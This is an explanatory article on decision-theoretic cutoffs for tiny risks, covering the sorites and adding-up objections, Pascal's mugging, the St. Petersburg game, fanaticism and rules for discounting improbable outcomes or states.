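# Cutoffs for tiny risks and the sorites objection to them, in decision theory and AI design

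## One risk of 2/10^100 against six of 1/10^100

A cutoff is a probability below which an agent treats a possibility as if it could not happen. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, the philosopher Martin Smith calls a risk *de minimis* when it is so small that a decision-maker may legitimately ignore it. Smith observes that people ignore small risks every day, but that attempts to build this habit into decision theory face several well-known difficulties. One is that an agent with a cutoff can act on a single risk of 2/10^100 while ignoring six risks of 1/10^100 that are, taken together, more probable.

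A commenter on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, raised a compact version of the puzzle under a post called "Torture vs Dust Specks Yet Again". The post returns to a question from the forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked in 2007 whether it is worse to torture one person for fifty years or to put a speck of dust in the eye of each of 3↑↑↑3 people. (The arrows are a notation for numbers far too long to write out.) The commenter imagined an AI that would slap people in the face to prevent events with a probability of 1 in 3↑↑↑3, and thought people would find it capricious and constantly interfering. An AI that ignored such improbable events would be easier to live with, but it would need a cutoff. The commenter asked why one risk of 2/10^100 should be worth the AI's processing power when six separate risks of 1/10^100 are not.

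The commenter called this a blunt form of the sorites paradox, the puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap. They said that the boundary is incoherent, which is a major failing in philosophy, but that an AI that intervenes too little may still be good to build. The commenter then retracted the whole comment as off topic and a misunderstanding of the thread's question, but the retraction doesn't affect the arithmetic.

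### Expected utility, and why anyone wants a cutoff

Nobody can estimate a probability of 1/10^100 by counting cases, so it is best read as a measure of how strongly the agent's evidence supports the event. It is roughly the chance that a fair coin lands heads 332 times in a row, and 2/10^100 is roughly the chance of 331 heads in a row.

The standard theory of choice under uncertainty tells an agent to pick the option with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how good or bad an outcome is, and the expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

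EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

The formula includes every term, however improbable, so even when p is tiny, a large enough u can make their product outweigh everything else in the sum. Lewis (2022), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, gives the example of a 10^-20 chance of a payoff of 10^40. Its expected value is 10^20, the same as that of a certain payoff of 10^20, and Lewis finds it counter-intuitive to treat the two as equivalent when making a decision.

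The best-known illustration is Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky described in a 2007 blog post and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later turned into a dialogue. In the version given in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging*, a stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless you hand over five dollars. You think the threat is almost certainly empty, but you can't put its probability at exactly zero, and the number of lives is so large that paying has the higher expected utility. If you object that the probability is too low, the mugger can name a number large enough that paying again has the higher expected utility, unless your probability for the threat shrinks as fast as the number grows. Most people think it would be absurd to pay.

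A cutoff set anywhere above the probability of the mugger's threat blocks the mugging, because the term with the astronomical number becomes zero. Philosophers call this family of rules small-probability discounting, or Nicolausian discounting, after the eighteenth-century mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas examine a cleaned-up version of it alongside expected value theory. Kosonen (2022) spends four of the six chapters of *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* on the proposal that agents should ignore tiny probabilities in practical decisions, and presents it as a response to cases such as the mugging in an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*.

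The rule "ignore probabilities below the cutoff" doesn't specify which probabilities the agent should compare with the cutoff. A per-item cutoff applies to each risk separately, while a joint cutoff applies to the probability that at least one of a group of risks comes about. The two can give different results whenever the agent faces several small risks, as they do in the commenter's puzzle.

### The arithmetic

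An agent with a per-item cutoff of 1.5/10^100 keeps the single risk of 2/10^100 in its calculation at its real probability, because that risk is above the cutoff. Whether a precaution is worth taking then depends on the expected utilities. Each of the six risks of 1/10^100 is below the cutoff, so the agent sets each to zero and counts their total as zero. Any cutoff above 1/10^100 and up to 2/10^100 would give the same result.

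How odd this is depends on how the six risks are related. If they are mutually exclusive, so that at most one of them can happen, the chance that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities, 6/10^100, which is three times the risk the agent acted on.

If the six risks are independent, meaning that one occurring doesn't change the probability of the others, two or more can occur together, and a plain sum counts those overlaps more than once. The exact probability that at least one occurs is 1 − (1 − p)^6, where p = 1/10^100, which expands to 6p − 15p² plus smaller terms. The correction of 15p² is about 1.5/10^199, so the answer differs from 6/10^100 only around the hundredth significant digit.

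At the other extreme, the six risks always occur together, perhaps because they have the same cause. The chance that at least one happens is then 1/10^100, half the probability of the single risk. In all other cases, that chance is between 1/10^100 and 6/10^100. The commenter's word "separate" suggests exclusive or independent risks, and the complaint about probability is sound for those, but it fails for risks that always occur together.

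Expected loss, however, is the same whether or not the risks are linked. Suppose each risk carries a harm of size L, and two harms are twice as bad as one. Overlap between the risks makes harm less likely but larger when it occurs, and these effects cancel. Six mutually exclusive risks give a 6/10^100 chance of losing L, while six that always occur together give a 1/10^100 chance of losing 6L. The expected loss is 6L/10^100 in both cases, compared with 2L/10^100 for the single risk.

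| Risks | Chance that at least one happens | Expected loss, separate harms | Per-item cutoff of 1.5/10^100 | Joint cutoff of 1.5/10^100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One risk of 2/10^100 | 2/10^100 | 2L/10^100 | act | act |
| Six, mutually exclusive | 6/10^100 | 6L/10^100 | ignore | act |
| Six, independent | almost exactly 6/10^100 | 6L/10^100 | ignore | act |
| Six, always together | 1/10^100 | 6L/10^100 | ignore | ignore |

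In the last row, even the joint cutoff gives a different result from expected utility. Anyone who adopts a cutoff accepts this, because the rule depends on a harm's probability, not its size, and six harms occurring together are a larger harm than one.

The factor of three also depends on the harms being separate. Suppose the six risks are six routes to one disaster that can happen only once, such as the death of everyone alive. The expected loss is then L multiplied by the chance that at least one route leads to the disaster. This loss can range from half to three times the expected loss of the single risk.

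An agent with no cutoff can coherently make the same choice as in the puzzle once we count the processing power the commenter asked about. Let L be 10^100 units, so that the single risk carries an expected loss of 2 units and each of the six carries 1. Suppose that examining and removing a risk takes processing power worth 1.5 units. An agent that maximises expected utility will use 1.5 units to save 2, but not to save 1. Removing all six risks would use 9 units to save 6. The agent therefore acts on the single risk and leaves the six alone.

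The difference shows when a single measure would remove all six risks for 1.5 units. An expected-utility maximiser takes the measure because it saves 6. An agent with a per-item cutoff counts each risk as zero and refuses, and it would refuse however few units the measure required, even if the harms were a million times worse. The objection to the cutoff should therefore be narrower than the commenter's. Leaving six small risks alone can be sensible, but defenders of the cutoff need to justify a rule that makes the agent do so even when it could remove the whole group for much less than the expected harm.

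### Two complaints in one

The comment conflates two complaints about cutoffs, only the second of which is a sorites argument. The first is that small risks add up, and an agent that ignores them one at a time never considers the total. The second is that no probability is a natural place for a cutoff.

*Pascal's mugging* distinguishes two problems with thresholds. The first is that any threshold seems arbitrary, since a critic can always ask why it is not ten times higher or lower. The second, which it calls "more fundamental", is that the verdict depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. For example, an existential risk (one that threatens humanity's survival or its whole future) of 1 in 100 per century is also a risk of about 1 in 5.2 billion per minute, because a century has about 52.6 million minutes. If the cutoff lies between those figures, the agent acts on the risk when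 it thinks in centuries and ignores it when it thinks in minutes. This is the adding-up complaint with 52.6 million small risks instead of six.

A per-item cutoff can even discard every possible outcome. If a number is picked at random from the real numbers between 0 and 1, each particular number has probability zero and so falls below any cutoff, although one of them must occur. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a post on the same forum, discusses this example and proposes that the agent group neighbouring outcomes before it discounts anything. The interval from 0.3 to 0.4, for instance, has a probability of one tenth, which no sensible cutoff would remove.

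A joint cutoff rests on the same idea. The agent calculates the probability that at least one of the six risks comes about. If the risks are mutually exclusive or independent, this is effectively 6/10^100, which is above the cutoff of 1.5/10^100, so all six stay in the calculation at full weight. This answers the adding-up complaint for six risks listed side by side in one decision, but the agent still has to decide which risks to pool, which is hard.

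Applying a cutoff to the combined probability of a group of risks does not answer the sorites objection, because combined probabilities lie on the same scale and can shrink by the same small steps. The objection can start from a one-in-a-million chance of some terrible harm. Lewis points out that people routinely act to prevent or insure against risks of that size. If the harm stays fixed and the probability is repeatedly cut by a tenth of one percent of its current value, it reaches 1/10^100 after about 216,000 cuts. No single cut seems able to turn a risk worth acting on into one worth ignoring. According to the tolerance principle, a trivial difference in probability never decides whether a risk deserves action. Anyone who accepts this principle and agrees that the first risk deserves action must therefore agree that the last one does too. A defender of a cutoff has to say that one of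 the cuts made the difference, or else explain how the line could be vague or gradual.

If anything, the joint form brings the paradox closer to the original heap, with risks in place of grains of sand. With a joint cutoff of 5.5/10^100, the agent ignores five mutually exclusive risks of 1/10^100 each. If a sixth is added, the agent must take all six seriously, even though the sixth is no different from the others and negligible on its own.

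Answering the sorites objection would not answer the adding-up objection either. Even if some fact made 1.5/10^100 the uniquely right cutoff, an agent that applied it to each risk separately would still ignore the six risks of 1/10^100 and act on the one of 2/10^100. The two objections are therefore independent, and a defender of cutoffs needs to answer both.

Specialists take the sorites complaint seriously. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, counts "a powerful continuum argument" among the difficulties for views that stop short of fanaticism, and defends such views all the same. (Fanaticism, in this literature, is the view that any sure good is worse than some tiny chance of a large enough good.)

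An agent that maximises expected utility also switches from acting to not acting at an exact probability, but it loses almost nothing by switching slightly too early or too late. If a precaution costs c and the harm is L, the switch comes at p = c/L, where the precaution is worth about what it costs. At a cutoff for tiny risks, the stakes can be enormous. Suppose L is 10^110 units and the cutoff is 1.5/10^100. The agent should then pay up to 15 billion units to remove a risk just above the cutoff but nothing to remove one just below it, even though the difference between the two risks is too small to measure. This gap in what the agent should pay grows without limit as L increases. Giving up the cutoff closes the gap but also removes the agent's protection from the mugger.

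## Deciding whether to ignore tiny risks at all

Under orthodox decision theory, an agent multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, however small that probability is. An agent could instead ignore probabilities below some cutoff. Kosonen reviews two arguments for the orthodox approach, but neither supports it much when the probability is 1/10^100.

One argument for maximising expected utility is that, over many independent gambles, an agent that does so will almost certainly gain close to the expected amount per gamble. But no realistic series of gambles is long enough for this to hold when the probability is 1/10^100. An agent that had run such a risk once a second since the Big Bang would have run it fewer than 10^18 times, almost certainly without the event ever happening. Kosonen illustrates this with a dialogue called "Pascal's Hell". Every fifty years Satan offers a bet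 that will either create a vast number of happy planets or put everyone on Earth through fifty years of agony. Even if humanity accepts all 20 million offers, its chance of ever winning is one in a googolplex (a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros). The prize is large enough to make each bet worth taking in expectation, so an expected-utility maximiser whose utility has no upper limit accepts every time and almost certainly brings about a billion years of torture.

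The other argument rests on a theorem that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function. However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, the best-known sets of conditions also imply that utility is bounded, meaning that it has finite limits. They therefore support a theory in which a tiny probability can have only a limited effect on a choice.

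### The St. Petersburg game

The oldest argument for stopping comes from a problem that Nicolaus Bernoulli sent to the mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort in 1713. Bernoulli's version used a die, and Gabriel Cramer simplified it to a coin in 1728. In the modern version, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins $2^n, where n is the number of flips. The expected winnings are

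½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

A player who maximises expected money should therefore pay any finite price to play, even though three games in four pay $4 or less.

Cramer replied that each extra coin is worth less the more money one has. If the value of a sum is its square root, Cramer's version of the game, which pays half as much, is worth only about 2.9 coins. Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, published a similar solution in 1738. But the paradox isn't specific to money. The mathematician Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that larger prizes can make up for the declining value of each coin.

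In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) blocks the reply by making the prize days of life. It is much harder to argue that the ten-thousandth day of a good life is worth less than the tenth. Someone who expects to live another fifty years, or about 18,260 days, and values every day equally should trade all fifty years for one play, because the game has infinite expected value. Half the time, they will have two days left to live. They gain days only if the first fourteen flips are all tails, which has a probability of 1 in 16,384. Monton concludes that expected-utility maximisers will sometimes end up, needlessly and with high probability, "on death's door".

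The problem arises even without an infinite sum. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2023) discusses a game whose prize is days of fun, along with a version that ends after a set number of flips. Suppose our player's game ends after 20,000 flips and awards nothing if no heads has appeared. Its expected value is 20,000 days, so the player should still give up fifty years for it. Pruss finds this even more paradoxical, because the shortened game is never better than the full one and is sometimes worse. He takes the argument to support ignoring small probabilities.

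### Bernoulli's proposal and its modern forms

Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and assumed to be zero" (Monton's translation). Jean le Rond d'Alembert and the Comte de Buffon made similar proposals later in the century. Monton revived the idea and named it Nicolausian discounting. His version treats small probabilities as zero whatever the utilities attached to them.

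In the game for days of life, every possible prize adds exactly one day to the expected value, so the discounted value in days is the number of prizes that survive the cutoff. With a cutoff of one in a million, nineteen prizes survive and the game is worth nineteen days. A cutoff low enough to seem harmless, such as 1/10^100, leaves much of the original problem in place. The game is then worth 332 days, so the agent would still give up almost eleven months for a game that usually pays four days or less.

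Monton holds that we ought to ignore small probabilities, so anyone who pays the mugger because of one makes a mistake. Nicholas J. J. Smith, in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014), holds only that we may ignore them. Martin Smith, a different author, also defines *de minimis* risk in terms of what we may ignore. The weaker view makes the charge of arbitrariness easier to answer, because two agents can draw the line in different places without either being wrong. It doesn't answer the complaint that small risks add up, which applies to a per-item cutoff wherever the agent draws the line.

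Smith's proposal may not apply to the commenter's six risks. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) distinguishes two readings of the proposal. On the reading Smith prefers, the cutoff for any gamble with finitely many outcomes is lower than the probability of its least likely outcome. The agent therefore ignores none of the six risks, and ignores nothing in a Pascal's mugging with finitely many outcomes. This reading avoids the inconsistency, but the cutoff then affects only gambles with infinitely many outcomes, such as the St. Petersburg game.

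### The case against stopping

People who design aircraft and buildings can't use a high cutoff. Certification standards for large airliners require manufacturers to show that a failure that would destroy the aircraft has a probability of at most about one in a billion per flight hour. A passenger can reasonably ignore such a risk on a single flight, but a manufacturer that ignored it across a whole fleet would kill people. Building codes similarly require structures to withstand earthquakes and storms that most of them will never meet. These cases are a good argument against a high cutoff, but they have little force against a cutoff of 1.5/10^100, which is some 90 orders of magnitude below the aviation standard.

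Wilkinson opposes any cutoff, however low. The paper opens with a donor who can use $2,000 either to save one person from malaria for certain or to fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance, possibly as low as 1 in 10^100, of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the far future. Many people doubt that infinite value makes sense, so Wilkinson's version of fanaticism uses only finite amounts. Under this version, a gamble with any probability above zero is better than the sure good if its finite prize is large enough.

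Most people find this incredible. Wilkinson shares this intuition but doubts that intuitions about small probabilities are reliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. These findings weaken the appeal to intuition but don't show that the intuition is wrong about a probability of 1/10^100. They could equally be evidence that people set their cutoffs far too high.

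The positive case for fanaticism begins with a chain of trades. Most people would trade a guaranteed good for a prize ten times as large at a probability 1 percent lower. If they always accept such trades, then after about 22,900 of them they hold a probability of 1/10^100 of an unimaginably large prize, and they have preferred every step to the one before. *Expected Value Fanaticism*, an essay on the website utilitarianism.net, presents such a chain as a devil's offers of extra years of life to someone on their deathbed. This is the sorites series again, with the prize growing as the probability shrinks, and Beckstead and Thomas build a trilemma on it. In this form, the sorites is a reason to have no cutoff at all, as well as a problem for anyone who sets one.

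Wilkinson adds an argument about scale. If an agent would give up some trivial sure good for a 1/10^100 chance of a vast one, and multiplying all the values by the same enormous factor shouldn't change its ranking, then it must also give up an enormous sure good for a 1/10^100 chance of a still vaster one. An agent can avoid this by refusing even the trivial trade. But then, somewhere between the probabilities it cares about and 1/10^100, there are two almost equal probabilities that it treats completely differently. At the higher one, a large enough prize outweighs any sure good, while at the lower one no prize outweighs even a trivial sure good. Wilkinson calls this sensitivity absurd. A cutoff creates this sensitivity, so its defenders have to accept it or find a way to make the cutoff less sharp.

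Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism must let their rankings of options depend on remote events they can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt. He argues that they must often also decline to rank two options the way they know they would if they learned more.

A different argument starts from the people affected. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) finds it the most compelling argument for fanaticism, though not a convincing one. In a simplified version, a billion people are in danger, divided into a million groups of a thousand. One programme will certainly save one group, chosen at random. Another has a one-in-a-million chance of saving everybody and otherwise saves nobody. Each person has a one-in-a-million chance of rescue under either programme. If only each person's prospects count, the programmes are equally good, and a one-in-a-million chance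 of saving a billion people is worth as much as saving a thousand for certain. The argument works just as well with 10^100 groups and a one-in-10^100 chance of saving everybody.

Tarsney rejects the premise that only each person's prospects count. Suppose humanity has to flee the Earth and can build only one of two spacecraft. Two rival theories are equally likely. On the first, the universe almost certainly contains millions of other civilisations, and on the second, we are probably alone. Design 1 works only if the first theory is true, and Design 2 works only if the second is. The choice doesn't affect any individual's chances. Still, Tarsney thinks it reasonable to prefer Design 2, because choosing Design 1 risks leaving a universe with no intelligent life ever again. If that preference is reasonable, a sure thousand lives can be better than a gamble, even when each person's chances are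 the same under both.

### Doing without a cutoff

**Bounded utility.** An agent can take every probability into account and still refuse the mugger if its utilities have a limit. Suppose the utility of saving N lives is N/(N + 10^10). This rises with every life saved but never reaches 1, so a 1/10^100 chance adds less than 1/10^100 to expected utility, whatever the mugger promises. Six equal, mutually exclusive chances of the same prize add six times as much as one, and describing one risk as several doesn't change the total. The agent still stops acting at some exact probability, but, as with any expected-utility maximiser, a tiny change in probability there changes expected utility only slightly. Bounded utility therefore answers both the adding-up complaint and the sorites complaint.

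This utility function causes other problems. It gives saving 990 billion lives a utility of 0.99, so an agent that could save them for certain would refuse a gamble with a 98 percent chance of saving any larger number and a 2 percent chance of saving nobody. In Wilkinson's terms, the agent has avoided the absurd sensitivity by letting the scale of the values change its ranking. If utility depends on all the value there has ever been, the agent's choices can also depend on how happy people were in ancient Egypt, because a happier past puts the agent closer to the limit and makes further good count for less. Kosonen shows that bounded theories, when combined with the view that the world's value is the sum of everyone's well-being, recommend some options that are better for no one and worse for some people.

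Bounded utility doesn't always stop an agent from favoring long shots either. Tarsney considers an agent that thinks humanity will probably survive and achieve a very good future. Saving one more life adds almost nothing to the utility of that future, so the agent may prefer a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction to saving a life for certain.

**Priors that shrink as the stakes grow.** The mugger's victim may be assigning too high a probability to the threat. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that an agent should be sceptical of any claim that it can decide the fate of N people, because few people can ever be in such a position. If the prior probability (the probability before any specific evidence) is about 1/N, a larger threat is no more persuasive than a small one. But probabilities that shrink only in proportion to the stakes can still leave expected utility infinite, as in the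 St. Petersburg game, where the chances halve each time the prize doubles. To keep expected utility finite in general, the probabilities have to fall faster than the stakes rise.

A prior that low is also hard to shift with evidence. To raise a claim from 1/10^100 to even odds, the evidence must favour it by 10^100 to one. For a threat against 3↑↑↑3 people, no evidence a human could take in would be enough, so the agent would keep refusing even after the mugger demonstrated magical powers. The approach also doesn't help with a game played with a coin the player knows to be fair.

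In real estimates, probabilities may not shrink enough as the promised stakes grow. Critics argue that astronomical estimates of humanity's future population come from models that are too simple, for example because they ignore the chance that humanity survives this century and dies out in the next. Tarsney accepts that better models tend to lower the estimates, but notes that even a small chance that the simple model is right can keep the expected value enormous. If an estimate is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low, the expected true value is about five times the estimate. Whether large promised stakes deserve small enough probabilities is partly an empirical question, so an agent can't settle it by choosing a convenient prior.

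**Stochastic dominance under background uncertainty.** *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2019) proposes relying on a much weaker principle than expected utility. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Almost everyone agrees that a rational agent should reject a dominated option. On its own, the principle rarely settles a choice. A long shot never dominates a sure gain, for example, because the sure gain is more likely to reach modest levels.

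This changes if the agent cares about the total value in the world and is very unsure what that total is. The total includes background value that the agent can't affect, such as the lives of past animals and distant aliens. A sure gain of s raises the chance that the total passes any given level by about s times the probability density of the background value at that level. A chance p of an enormous gain raises it by about p times the chance that the background value alone falls short of that level. When the background value is very spread out, its density is low everywhere, so the small chance of an enormous gain can raise the probability of passing every level by more than the sure gain does.

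Tarsney's approximate condition is that the long shot dominates when its probability p is greater than s/R, where s is the sure gain and R is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the background value. This holds if the prize is large enough and the background distribution has heavy enough tails, so that extreme totals are not too improbable. Uncertainty about past human lives alone puts R in the billions of lives. If R is one billion and the sure gain is one life, an agent is rationally required to take any chance above about one in a billion of a sufficiently vast gain. Including animals makes R larger and the threshold lower.

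Far below the threshold, the principle requires neither option, so the agent may choose either. With R at one billion lives, a risk of 1/10^100 would require action only if the sacrifice were less than 10^-91 of a life. The agent may therefore ignore all seven of the commenter's risks. If one measure would remove several mutually exclusive risks, their probabilities are added together, because dominance compares whole options. The threshold also depends on the size of the sacrifice. When a risk falls below it, acting becomes optional rather than required, but nothing is set to zero.

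This way of treating tiny risks is attractive, but it stops giving guidance in exactly the cases that prompted the debate. It also depends on adding up value impartially across the whole universe, which many people don't do. And it makes an agent's obligations vary with its uncertainty about prehistoric animals, which is uncomfortably close to making them depend on facts about ancient Egypt.

### The debate in 2026

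Recent work has made both extremes harder to defend. Tarsney argues against fanaticism with a money pump, a series of choices that leaves an agent certainly worse off than it needed to be. A fanatic prefers some games, similar to the St. Petersburg game, to any prize they can give. Suppose there are three such games, one with good prizes, one with slightly better prizes and one with slightly worse prizes. The agent can take the good game outright, or it can play the better game, see what it has won, and then either keep the prize or switch to the worse game, which uses a new coin. Because it foresees that it will want to switch whatever it wins, it takes the good game at the start, although playing the better game and keeping the prize would have given it more in every case. A fanatic can reply that no agent should expect to avoid money pumps when infinitely many outcomes are possible, and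 Tarsney considers this the best reply available.

The argument against the opposite extreme is closer to the commenter's puzzle. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2025), Tarsney argues that a fully general refusal to let tiny probabilities outweigh sure goods conflicts with very weak principles. Suppose a wheel has a thousand equally likely sectors, each with its own outcome. An agent always prefers a large enough sure improvement to a one-in-a-thousand shift in probability, and one unit of value is large enough. Someone offers to improve every sector by one unit and then take a thousand units from one sector. The agent accepts because it ignores the one-in-a-thousand loss. The person then makes the same offer for each of the other sectors. After a thousand trades, every sector has gained and lost a thousand units, so the agent is back where it began, even though it preferred each step to the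 one before.

This is the extreme case of the adding-up complaint, in which the ignored losses cancel every gain. The circle of preferences gets longer as the ignored probability gets smaller, so at 1/10^100 nobody could lead an agent around it in practice. Tarsney agrees that this makes the problem less severe but still thinks that circular preferences are a serious flaw.

Some forms of cutoff avoid the circle because they apply to the probability of an outcome rather than to how much an action changes that probability, but they miss many of the cases that worry people. If the chance of human extinction this century is 1 percent, no sensible cutoff excludes it. A donation that lowers that chance by one part in a trillion then still gets its full expected value, so the agent can prefer the donation to saving lives for certain.

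Tarsney's position is a constrained permissivism. On this view, rational agents may have bounded utilities and may leave some extreme trade-offs unranked, but they must not be fanatics without limit or dismiss every tiny shift in probability. Tarsney cites recent work on both sides: a forthcoming defence of fanaticism by Kowalczyk, and two 2025 attempts to avoid it, one by Hong and one by Bottomley and Williamson.

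The permission to ignore tiny risks may be narrower in practice than it sounds. Tarsney compares spending $3,500 on public health, which saves about one life, with spending it on preventing extinction. On the book's assumptions, spending it on preventing extinction has between a 1 in 700 trillion and a 1 in 300 billion chance of securing an astronomically good future. The threshold for stochastic dominance falls inside that range, and Tarsney thinks a careful analysis would probably favour preventing extinction. There is also a minute chance that you are carrying a new pathogen capable of ending humanity. Maximising expected value might require you to wear full protective equipment to work every day, but Tarsney thinks you may decline.

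## Choosing what the cutoff applies to within one decision

An agent that ignores small probabilities still has to decide what its cutoff applies to. It needs a rule for what counts as one possibility if it uses a per-item cutoff, and a rule for which possibilities to count together if it uses a joint cutoff.

### Three missile tests

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, describes two military commanders, Boris and Doris, who each want to test the same new missile. A successful test is worth 10 units. Both commanders have an absolute duty not to kill civilians, which Barrington represents by treating such a killing as infinitely bad. Without a cutoff, any risk of killing a civilian would rule out the test, so both commanders ignore probabilities below 0.003.

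Boris and Doris are each deciding whether to test a missile that has a 0.004 chance of malfunctioning and hitting a building. Boris's missile would hit a building with 100 civilians inside. That risk is above the cutoff, so he may not test. Doris's missile would hit one of two buildings, one with 99 civilians inside and the other with 101, and the chance is 0.002 for each. Both risks are below the cutoff, so Doris ignores them, treats the test as certain to succeed, and goes ahead. Yet the two tests have the same chance of killing civilians and the same expected number of deaths, 0.4.

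Boris could get the same permission by redescribing his situation. If he counts malfunctions in the first and second halves of the flight as separate possibilities, each might have a 0.002 chance. The natural reply is that this is a bad description, since nothing Boris cares about depends on when the missile fails. But Barrington points out that Doris's case isn't strictly a matter of redescription. Her situation really contains two possible disasters, so the right description of her decision mentions both.

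The same trick works on much larger risks. Suppose a missile being tested has a 90 percent chance of malfunctioning and hitting one of 301 buildings, each equally likely to be hit and each with a different number of people inside. The chance of hitting any particular building is just under 0.003, so a commander with Doris's cutoff ignores all 301 possibilities and runs the test, even though it will probably kill a building full of people. An agent with such a cutoff ignores a harm, however probable, if it can be divided into enough different outcomes that each one falls below the cutoff.

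One repair is to lower the cutoff as the number of possibilities rises. Doris's test could kill civilians in two ways and Boris's in only one, so her cutoff could be half of his, and then neither may test. Barrington answers with a third commander, Morris, whose missile has a slightly smaller chance of malfunctioning, just under 0.003. Morris ignores the risk and may test. Suppose that if the test succeeds, he will also receive one of 1,000 different prizes, chosen at random. Each successful outcome then has a probability of about 0.001, so every possibility is below 0.003 and Morris ignores them all. If he lowers the cutoff enough to count the prizes, he must also count the malfunction, which is about three times as probable as any one of them. He is then no longer allowed to test, even though the only change was the offer of a prize.

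Barrington finds a similar fault in a cutoff set as a fraction of the most probable state's probability. Dividing the safe outcome into two equally likely versions halves that cutoff. A risk that was negligible can then start to count, although the risk itself has not changed.

*How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss 2022) gives a simpler case that involves no disaster. A lottery picks a whole number at random from −1 to N and pays the player that many dollars. If N is 998, there are 1,000 equally likely results and the average payment is $498.50. With a cutoff of 1/100, the player ignores every result as too improbable and sees no reason to play, although the most they can lose is a dollar.

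Pruss also considers a more charitable reading, on which the player ignores improbable results only until the ignored probabilities add up to the cutoff. In this lottery the player would ignore ten results. Ignoring the ten lowest raises the average to $503.50, and ignoring the ten highest lowers it to $493.50. The rule doesn't specify which results to ignore first. That choice makes little difference here, but it would determine the player's decision if the top prize were astronomically large.

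### Ignoring improbable outcomes

Kosonen works through a series of more exact rules. Under the simplest, called naive discounting, the agent drops every outcome with a probability below the cutoff, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and then chooses by expected utility.

The agent needs a way to count outcomes. Kosonen suggests treating two outcomes as different only if the agent prefers one to the other. This deals with Boris's redescription, because he doesn't care when the missile fails. It also helps with an example from Beckstead and Thomas, in which someone offers you ten years of happy life with probability one half. The ten years could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each very improbable. If you counted each way separately, you would ignore them all and be indifferent to the offer. If you have no preference among them, you can count them as one outcome.

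But slight preferences are common, and under this rule any of them can push a risk below the cutoff. Barrington treats both of Doris's possible disasters as infinitely bad, so the rule would count them as one. But if Doris would rather kill 99 people than 101, she has to count the two disasters separately, and the rule again permits her to test the missile. The rule doesn't help with Pruss's lottery either, because every result pays a different amount. An agent could lower its cutoff until some outcomes are above it, but Kosonen notes that this isn't always possible. It fails when every outcome has probability zero, as when the prize is a number picked at random between 0 and 1.

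Naive discounting also violates dominance. Suppose one option has a chance below the cutoff of paying $1,000,000 and otherwise pays nothing, while another is certain to pay nothing. The first option is never worse and might be much better, but the agent is indifferent between them.

Lexical discounting repairs this by letting the ignored outcomes break ties. The agent would now choose the chance of $1,000,000. Kosonen shows that the repair isn't enough, using two gambles and a cutoff of 0.03:

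| State | Chance | Gamble X | Gamble Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | $10 | $10 |
| 2 | 0.01 | $10 | $100 |
| 3 | 0.01 | $100 | $100 |
| 4 | 0.49 | $0 | $0 |

Y pays at least as much as X in every state and $90 more in state 2. With X, the agent ignores the 0.01 chance of $100 and rescales the 0.5 chance of $10 to 0.5/0.99, so X is worth about $5.05. With Y, the agent ignores a 0.02 chance of $100 and rescales the 0.49 chance of $10 to 0.49/0.98, so Y is worth $5. The agent prefers X, and there is no tie to break. Raising the prize in state 2 from $10 to $100 makes the gamble worth less to the agent, because it ignores the chance of $100.

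An agent could check for dominance first and discount only afterwards. Kosonen considers this ad hoc, and Beckstead and Thomas note that it gives implausible results when one option almost dominates another. If Y paid one cent less in state 1, it would no longer dominate X, and the agent would go back to choosing X.

### Ignoring improbable states

When comparing X and Y, the agent ignored different events for each gamble. State discounting avoids this by applying the cutoff to states, which are ways the world might be, independent of the agent's choice. The agent ignores states 2 and 3 for both gambles and finds that X and Y pay the same in the other two. It then breaks the tie by full expected value, which is $6.90 for Y and $6 for X, so it chooses Y.

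States can be divided as finely as outcomes, so the agent again needs a way to group them. Kosonen proposes grouping two states together if each option's outcome is equally good in both. The grouping then depends on which options the agent is considering. Kosonen examines three versions.

**Pairwise state discounting** groups the states afresh for every pair of options. Suppose the cutoff is 0.02, so that the agent counts a probability of exactly 0.02, and a machine picks a number from 1 to 100 at random:

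| Number | Chance | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | $1,000 | $10 | $1,000 |
| 2 | 0.01 | $1,000 | $10 | $1 |
| 3 to 100 | 0.98 | $0 | $10 | $1 |

When the agent compares A with B, it groups the numbers 1 and 2 together, because A pays $1,000 for both and B pays $10 for both. Their combined probability is 0.02, so the agent counts them. A is worth $20 and B is worth $10, so the agent prefers A.

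Only the number 1 leads to C's large prize. That state has a probability of 0.01, so the agent ignores it when comparing B with C. In the remaining states, B pays $10 and C pays $1, so the agent prefers B.

When the agent compares C with A, the numbers 1 and 2 form separate states, because C pays $1,000 for one and $1 for the other. Each has a probability of 0.01, and the agent ignores both. In the remaining states C pays $1 and A pays nothing, so the agent prefers C. It therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and whichever it chooses, it would rather have one of the others.

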